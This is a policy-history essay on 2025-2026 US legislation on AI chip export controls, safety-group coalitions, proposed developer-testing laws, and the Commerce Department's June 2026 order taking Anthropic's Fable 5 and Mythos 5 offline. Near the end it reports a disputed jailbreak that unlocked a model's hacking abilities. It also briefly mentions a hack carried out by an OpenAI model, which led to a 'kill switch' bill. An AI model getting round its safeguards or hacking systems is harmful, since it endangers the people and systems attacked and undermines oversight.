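The bill would still allow H200 sales to China case by case. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he wished it banned that chip too. A ban would change little for now. Nvidia has said its H200 licenses attracted little interest in China, and Faisal, in an article described below, wrote that the company had stopped selling the chip there. But a later administration could approve H200 sales in large numbers unless Congress had the votes to block them, and the number sold greatly affects America's advantage in compute.

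The bill also orders the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for winning the AI race against China, but it doesn't require developers to test their models.

### The Chip Security Act

Safety groups had the most reason to care about the Chip Security Act, since a system for tracking chips might one day help enforce an agreement on AI. Its House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the House defense bill in June 2026 (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). His amendment would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on ways of detecting smuggled chips, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. Exported data-center chips covered by the controls would then need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted them to China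 or another embargoed country.

Instead of location verification, Commerce could accept periodic audits at the buyer's data center or regular statements from a trusted American company that all of its chips are accounted for. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and company.

Reporting is also optional in Huizenga's text, under which Commerce "may" require companies to tell BIS when they can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. Tom Cotton's stricter Senate version would require location tracking and make exporters report diversion or tampering, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

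Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. This is probably the most valuable part of the bill for anyone who hopes to build oversight on chip tracking. But the requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so the government would learn nothing new about what American developers have at home. Commerce could also waive all the requirements if it found that they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and met some other conditions. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and the figures behind its finding.

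*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk post, criticized the version the House committee had approved in March. Rehman disclaimed any legal expertise, but the main complaints are sound. "Periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Inspectors in the Super Micro case reportedly saw dummy servers. Rehman also expected advanced AI to arrive before some of the deadlines, and assumed that the chip industry had pressed for the extra time, but offered no direct evidence.

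The bill also became weaker between March and June. The March text required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text required them only as far as they fit Commerce's recommendations to Congress, so a department that wanted to protect chip sales could recommend very little. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

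### The MATCH Act and remote access

China could also get around the controls by making its own chips. To print the smallest circuits, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which Chinese companies can't buy. But they can still buy many of the older deep ultraviolet machines, which Huawei and others use to make less efficient but usable chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the main supplier.

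The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act directs the Commerce and State departments to press allied governments to restrict these sales. If the allies don't comply, the United States would apply its own export rules to their companies. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. ASML has told investors it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

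Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks China probably won't make its own advanced chips for years without the machines, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). If he is right, this bill could do more than the other two to keep China behind in the long run. It would also require the biggest sacrifice from America's allies, who would have to give up sales to protect an American lead.

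The Remote Access Security Act has had a less certain path. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using controlled American chips over the internet, a loophole that the Commerce Department's November rule only partly closed. Negotiators seem to have addressed part of the same problem with remote-access language in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Dave McCormick backed.

### Three committee votes

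The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bills one at a time between January and April 2026.

| Bill | House committee vote | Lead senators | Support from safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | January 21, 42–2 | Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Chip Security Act | March 26, 42–0 | Tom Cotton | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
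| MATCH Act | April 22, approved | Pete Ricketts, with Chuck Schumer and others | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI |

The January vote was the hardest for Republicans because Trump had just allowed H200 sales and David Sacks publicly opposed the bill. The far-right activist Laura Loomer also opposed it, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Sacks shared a post claiming that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating the bill, whereas Nvidia had spent the previous fall blaming AI doomers for the GAIN AI Act.

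Mast, who wrote the bill, responded that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s and that he himself would advise against it. He told the committee that if the chips were only for playing Halo, he would have no business interfering with Nvidia's sales. But he also presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits and said the administration had given technical help with the text.

Republicans were still unwilling to criticize Trump. A Democrat proposed adding a nonbinding statement that selling the H200 to China endangered national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Most of the same Republicans then voted to let Congress review such sales, even though that would take some power from the president.

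A week before the vote on the Chip Security Act, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in the smuggling case. The indictment gave the effort to pass the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill the day before the vote. On the day of the vote, Mast said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

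In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the MATCH Act along with several less prominent bills on enforcement. It voted 44–0 to give the government ten years to bring cases over export violations, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It also approved the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers who report smuggling.

### What the safety groups endorsed

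ARI endorsed all three main bills and the whistleblower bill. In *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*, Brad Carson predicted that chips would become "the foundation of military and economic power" and complained that gaps in the controls were letting competitors challenge America's lead. ARI also supported the White House's request for another $215 million for BIS. That part of its campaign got less attention, but export rules need people to enforce them.

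The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act as a response to "one of the most urgent gaps in U.S. national security". It called location verification a proven technology that needed no kill switches, backdoors or changes to hardware. It was answering Nvidia's supporters, who had warned that foreign customers wouldn't trust chips that the American government could interfere with. The Action Fund and ARI both described the bill as requiring location verification, but Huizenga's text is weaker than that.

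On June 17, safety groups and China hawks signed a joint letter, which FDD Action published as *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The letter asked the leaders of both chambers to put five measures in the defense bill: the three main bills, the Remote Access Security Act and a bill to punish Chinese companies for distilling American models.

Two of the 22 signers, Eric Gastfriend of ARI and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, ran safety groups. Five came from FDD or FDD Action, and most of the others were from conservative or security-minded think tanks. David Feith and Chris McGuire, who had signed with ARI in 2025, signed again. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sign. The letter listed affiliations only to identify the signers, so it was not formally a statement by their organizations.

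The signers warned that smuggling, remote access and distillation would make the race "far harder to win", and wrote that the United States and its allies should shape the future of AI. They discussed drones, censorship and surveillance, but not accidents, testing AI systems or losing control of them. A reader who didn't know who Gastfriend and Steinhauser were couldn't tell that any signer worried about American AI.

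ARI used similar language when the bills advanced in the Senate in July. "America is the world's leader in AI, but that leadership is at risk," Carson said, as quoted in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. He argued that the bills would help the government stop foreign actors from getting the technology they needed to "outpace U.S. innovation". None of these endorsements mentioned the safety case for chip controls.

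### Into the Senate package, and stuck

Banks and Warren introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on April 30 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. On July 14, news broke that Senate Armed Services Committee chairman Roger Wicker had put all three bills in his managers' package. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted, called this "a big win for China hawks".

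But on the same day, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill. They opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own defense bill that month by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The chip bills had bipartisan support but were now attached to a defense bill the parties were fighting over.

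Conservatives lobbied the House over the summer. On August 27, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to demand that the final defense bill include the three measures. They called American dominance in advanced AI chips a security and economic "imperative", according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). No safety group signed the letter, which was probably sensible because Republican leaders were more likely to listen to Heritage Action than to ARI.

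### Nvidia, AMD and the White House

The technology industry tried to get the bills removed. On September 3, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders. They argued that the Chip Security Act would reinforce a perception that American products can't be trusted, and that even the impression of more government control was harmful. They also argued that the MATCH Act would damage diplomacy with the allies whose help it needed.

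By the end of the month, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Much the same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act.

During Xi Jinping's state visit that September, Schumer and Warren held a news conference to demand votes on the bills. Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". A White House spokesperson replied that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let technology flow abroad, and that Trump had the most rigorous export controls in modern history. The spokesperson didn't say whether Trump would accept the bills.

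The administration had avoided a clear public position on the package for months and still had not given one in July. Sacks had attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, however, and Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three bills. Without a clear public position from the administration, Republicans could vote for the bills without openly defying Trump, and Nvidia could still hope that he would help defeat them.

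### The Nvidia inquiries

In November, reports about Megaspeed, the Singapore company already under suspicion, turned a dispute over export rules into a national scandal. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang lost his job over the scandal and got it back with Trump's support.

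The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned Huang behind closed doors on December 1. The session lasted more than 11 hours, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang denied compromising national security, according to Javaid and Bond's *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified separately the next day and contradicted him, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

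On December 3, Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China, but Huang now said he "regretfully" believed they were. He blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia's chips pass through several companies, and said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had complied with every export law and had never knowingly diverted a chip.

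Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, but was still looking into it. He had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating the company. When Nvidia tried to check its shipments, he said, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. Huang also denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information, but admitted he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about the relationship.

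Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Some wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The hearing confirmed a fact that supporters of the Chip Security Act had struggled to get Nvidia to admit. It did not show that Nvidia had broken the law, or that location verification, which can't detect remote use, would have caught Megaspeed.

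Nvidia, which had campaigned for years against tighter controls, had already started to make concessions. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The software would provide some of the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require.

### Where the defense bill stands

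Scott, whose committee handles export controls in the Senate, had not publicly backed the three bills before the day of the hearing. He endorsed them that day, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted, quoting Politico.

Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker who had to approve the package. Leaders expected to release the text within days. Negotiators had kept the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales and the 30-day review for other chips. Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, but could choose which. Allied countries would get 150 days to match the American controls on chipmaking machines, and ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned that work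 outright.

Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and Trump has to sign it. He could threaten a veto or ask for changes, though vetoing the whole defense bill to protect chip sales would be awkward during this scandal. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested he might have to bargain. After what happened to the GAIN AI Act, the coalition has reason to wait for the final text before declaring success.

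### Who moved the bills?

China hawks wrote the bills and did most of the work to advance them. Mast and Huizenga sponsored two of them in the House, and Banks, Cotton and Ricketts led in the Senate. John Moolenaar cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). All of them had security reasons to act, and Mast controlled his committee's agenda. Without Gastfriend and Steinhauser, the June letter would still have had 20 signers. The 42–0 vote probably did not depend on any lobbyist.

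Democrats also had their own reasons. At the hearing, Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development, but she argued that people should agree on keeping American AI from the Chinese military whatever they think of AI regulation. Her support for the chip bills therefore did not depend on the safety groups' views, though she shares some of them.

The safety groups may have contributed most to the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's text lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", a method that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and elsewhere had studied. Hawks wanted to stop smuggling but needed evidence that tracking was practical, and researchers concerned about AI risk supplied some of it. That research may have mattered more than any endorsement. But no public record shows who brought the idea to Huizenga or Cotton,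 and the House text made the method optional.

The inquiries came too late to explain how the bills got into the Senate package. All three had cleared the House committee by April and were in Wicker's package by July, almost four months before the scandal. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10 that the allegations would probably lead to new laws, but the measures it described were already candidates for the defense bill. The Super Micro indictment had helped the bills earlier, though it came two months after the committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act.

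The inquiries probably mattered more in the final negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed. Nvidia was again asking the White House for help in September. After the scandal broke, Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Hawks outside Congress also saw an opportunity, and Scissors and Wong accused Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. Lawmakers who might have dropped the bills as a favor to Nvidia now had good reason to avoid being seen helping the company.

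The bills might have survived anyway. The House's 2025 defense bill had no version of the GAIN AI Act, but by 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three new bills, almost unanimously where the count is known. That gave the hawks a stronger negotiating position than a year earlier. But Scott did not publicly support the bills while FDD Action, ARI and American Compass campaigned for them through the spring and summer. He signed off on them shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

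## Did the alliance produce rules for AI developers?

By early December 2026, three chip bills were close to becoming law, but Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to test their models, publish the results or report accidents. The Republicans who led the chip bills did not lead any of the main attempts to pass such a law. The toughest federal action against a developer came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline, which was not the kind of oversight the safety groups had asked for.

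### A testing bill named for American dominance

An AI oversight bill written in security language was before Congress before ARI's chip campaign was fully under way. On December 19, 2024, Republican Senator Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act with Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. Four of the five had outlined the idea earlier that year. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described that outline as the first in Congress to address only extreme risks from advanced AI.

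The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) was much stricter than its name suggests. It would have let a new office in the Commerce Department keep a model off the market. The rules would have covered general-purpose models and models built for fields such as biology, chemistry or hacking, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to American users.

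The office would have had a year to design an evaluation. Developers would then have run it on their own models before release and sent in the results. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) called this a "take-home test". The evaluation would have measured how much a model helped someone create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what that person could do without it.

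If the office chose to open a review, it would have 90 days to score the results against a standard rubric. It could prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough about the risks, but it would have to explain why. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

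The bill would also have required chip sellers and cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and owners of the largest data centers to report those centers' locations to the office. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H200s at their 8-bit speed. At full capacity, a data center of that size would take less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have learned where the largest clusters in the United States were, which it would not have under the Chip Security Act.

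The security framing limited the bill's reach, however. The bill let the office require tests only for the five kinds of threat, so the office could not make a developer check whether a model might escape human control. It could only study such dangers and report on them to Congress. Developers would have had to follow standards for red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws) during training, but the evaluation and the government's review applied only to models that were about to leave their developer's custody. A company could have used a dangerous model internally for as long as it liked without either.

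King's release said the new office would keep the American industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries". The release also promised developers a "presumption of approval", which does not appear in the bill.

Safety groups welcomed the bill anyway. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, praised it in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. In a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson called it "the first comprehensive legislation we've seen addressing the existential risks posed by AI". Carson was willing to talk about existential risk when a bill had "American Dominance" in its title, but he didn't mention it four months later when he campaigned against the H20.

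The bill never got a hearing or a vote, so nobody found out whether the word "dominance" could win Republican support for testing. Romney was retiring, and that Congress ended two weeks after he introduced it. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists the bill's introduction as the only action, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* marks it as defunct.

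In September 2025 Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that went further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. The dangers it listed included loss of control. Hawley is a China hawk who had proposed cutting off AI cooperation with China, so his bill shows that a hawk can want strict rules for American developers. But the chip campaign probably doesn't deserve credit for the bill, because Hawley had distrusted big technology companies for years and talked about AI mostly as a threat to workers and children.

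### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The safety groups' clearest win in Congress was the defeat of federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to Built In, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI measures in the first half of that year. Ted Cruz wrote a Senate version that used federal broadband money to press states to comply. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

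Republicans had several reasons to dislike the clause that were unrelated to chips. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, wanted states to be able to protect children online. She also wanted to protect musicians, whose voices Tennessee had shielded from AI imitation in 2024. She briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz, then dropped it. Seventeen Republican governors objected to defend their states' powers. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about the clause when she voted for the bill and called it a violation of states' rights. Steve Bannon, who also campaigned against it, had been warning that AI would wipe out entry-level jobs.

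Safety groups, including ARI and Encode, also lobbied against the clause, but child-safety advocates and state officials were more useful allies on this than China hawks. The China argument mostly helped the clause's supporters, who said that 50 sets of state rules would slow America in the race with China.

The 99–1 margin also overstates senators' enthusiasm for removing the clause. Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, so the margin is very weak evidence of what other senators thought of AI oversight.

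House Republican leaders soon tried again to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language. Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put preemption in the defense bill. Negotiators left both preemption and the GAIN AI Act out of the bill in December. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

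The safety groups lost on chips but won on preemption in the same defense bill. The White House had helped kill the GAIN AI Act, but it got nothing from Congress on preemption because too many Republicans had their own reasons to resist.

### State laws and House drafts

Defeating preemption mattered because states were writing rules for AI developers and Congress was not. California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared such measures through June 2026 and found that modest bills resembling what companies already did had become law, while the strictest had failed. The laws that passed are still the closest thing the United States has to statutory oversight. Democrats controlled all three legislatures, so the laws did not need the support of Republican China hawks to pass.

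The state laws also gave Congress something to copy or replace. In early June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft came only a few weeks after the Illinois bill and a White House order on AI security.

The draft would set federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for limits on the states. According to Roll Call (2026), it would for three years block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. A summary from Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". California would also lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

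LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised Congress not to pass it as written. The group asked for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan revised their plan and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), larger developers would have more duties. The duties include publishing model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), keeping a risk management plan, assessing catastrophic risks, reporting serious incidents and hiring independent auditors. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI developers, had disliked the first draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases,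 Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, partly because it took less power from the states.

On the same day, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described another House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors were responding to a hack by an OpenAI model. An accident like that supports the case for oversight without relying on the China argument.

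Obernolte promised that the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". So a lawmaker can defend duties on developers in almost the same words that ARI used for chip controls, which is mildly encouraging for the groups' strategy. But Obernolte probably didn't need ARI's example, since Republicans had talked this way about AI long before ARI existed.

None of this had become law by the fall. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The chip bills avoided this problem because they were attached to the defense bill.

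### What the chip hawks did

If working together on chips had turned hawks into supporters of oversight, the change should appear first among the lawmakers who led the chip bills. The table lists how they voted on the 2025 preemption clause. The last column shows whether each was a main sponsor of the dominance act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the FRONTIER Act, and any notable promises they made.

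| Lawmaker | Chip bills | Preemption clause, 2025 | Testing or disclosure by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Jim Banks (R) | GAIN, AI OVERWATCH | Voted to remove it | Not a main sponsor |
| Sen. Tom Cotton (R) | Chip Security, GAIN | Voted to remove it | Not a main sponsor |
| Sen. Pete Ricketts (R) | MATCH | Voted to remove it | Not a main sponsor |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren (D) | GAIN, AI OVERWATCH | Voted to remove it | Not a main sponsor; promised to fight to rein in AI development |
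| Rep. John Moolenaar (R) | GAIN, AI OVERWATCH | Voted for the bill containing it | Not a main sponsor |
| Rep. Bill Huizenga (R) | Chip Security | Voted for the bill containing it | Not a main sponsor |
| Rep. Brian Mast (R) | AI OVERWATCH | Voted for the bill containing it | Not a main sponsor |
| Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | GAIN | Voted against the bill containing it | Not a main sponsor; said in 2025 he was writing an "AGI Safety Act" |

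The preemption column is almost useless for telling hawks apart, because every senator but one voted the same way and the House members, who were voting on Trump's whole budget, split by party. Moolenaar, Huizenga and Mast voted for the budget again in July after the Senate had removed the preemption clause, so they evidently did not consider it essential, though their votes don't show whether they liked it.

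Only two lawmakers have anything listed in the last column, and both are Democrats. Krishnamoorthi told a hearing of the Select Committee in June 2025 that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. His planned bill would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, to be aligned with human values. Warren has wanted to regulate large technology companies for most of her career. Both would probably have been open to rules for AI developers even without the fight over the H20.

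Senator Jack Reed is the best example of someone who supported both oversight of AI developers and limits on chip exports. He cosponsored the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, an oversight bill, and later backed the GAIN AI Act, a chip export bill. Because he supported oversight first, the chip campaign can't have persuaded him to support it.

Even a full row of Republican votes for testing would not show that safety groups caused them. Lawmakers might have read about the OpenAI hack, heard from parents or decided that AI companies had too much power. It would be good evidence of the groups' influence if a lawmaker who opposed duties on developers worked with ARI or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on chips, then changed position and cited their arguments as the reason. None of the eight is known to have done this. Some might if the FRONTIER Act gets a vote, and that vote would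 be a much better test of the groups' influence than anything in the table.

### Other conservatives wanted testing

A different part of the right did support mandatory testing. In 2026 a coalition led by Humans First, a group aligned with the MAGA movement, wrote to Trump asking for an executive order. Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight* reports that the coalition called for compulsory safety evaluations of the most capable models before release, with government audits like those for aviation and nuclear power. The coalition said it did not trust companies to police themselves. Its concerns included cyberattacks, fraud, elections, biosecurity and the financial system.

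According to Developments Today, Bannon signed the letter along with Amy Kremer from Humans First. So did two people from safety groups, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. Steinhauser also signed the June letter on chips, and Bannon had given Banks a friendly platform for the GAIN AI Act, so the two alliances share some people. But the testing letter relied on populist distrust of technology companies rather than on the think tanks and former security officials who signed the chip letters.

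The letter is the best evidence that safety groups could get conservatives to ask for oversight in plain terms. Its signers asked the government to test American models, a request missing from all the chip letters, and they did not have to pretend that testing would give America an advantage. Nobody has said publicly that Steinhauser's work on chips helped him recruit the other signers. He came from Republican campaigns and presumably already had plenty of conservative contacts.

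Trump's executive order of June 2 was far more limited. According to S&P Global (2026), it directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Developers could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

### Campaign money

The fight over AI oversight also moved into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework for AI instead of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the state's safety law for frontier developers. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates,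 so the network was a serious threat to anyone planning a similar bill.

Carson and Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman who also lobbies for Starr, started Public First that November to support candidates who favor safeguards. It later claimed to have raised $80 million. Its agenda included both oversight and chip controls, and its early advertising campaigns reflected this by supporting two Republicans: Blackburn, who was running for governor and had led the effort against preemption, and Ricketts, who led the MATCH Act in the Senate.

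The choice of Ricketts is awkward for anyone who wants to keep AI oversight separate from China controls. He had voted against preemption, but so had 98 other senators, and he stood out on AI for his work to keep technology from China. Supporting him makes sense if China hawks are potential allies on oversight who need a reason to back it. If Ricketts never does, money given to make AI companies safer will have helped a senator who would have fought for chip controls anyway.

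### How export controls took two models offline

In June 2026 the government used its export control powers to restrict an AI model directly. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, was available to selected users. On June 12, Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department sent the company a letter suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the suspension covered the company's own foreign employees.

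The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone, including Americans. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The R Street Institute pointed out that even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, any American could have passed the models' answers to one.

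The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a license for some export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters often come before a public rule, but this one was broader than any previously known.

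It is doubtful whether the law allows this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to people from every country. The letter also cited Commerce's power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

The harder problem is whether using Fable is an export at all. When a company shows controlled technology to a German engineer in California, export law can treat this as shipping it to Germany, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But this applies only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that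 potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company can distill Fable by asking it enough questions, and so obtain much of the technology. Anthropic has complained about this practice. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model from its answers should not be enough to make access to it a deemed export. A legal technology company made a similar argument in a lawsuit on June 23.

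The administration would have had a better legal basis if it had put advanced models on the public list of controlled items. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's BIS had rescinded it a year earlier as a burden on innovation.

### Why the government did it, and why it stopped

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) said the warning came from an Amazon researcher, through the company's chief executive. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking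 abilities.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said the trick amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It also said testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a general way to break them. But a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them.

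Concern about China may also have been a motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which raised fears of distillation. Anthropic said the government never brought this up.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert dates the end of the order to June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

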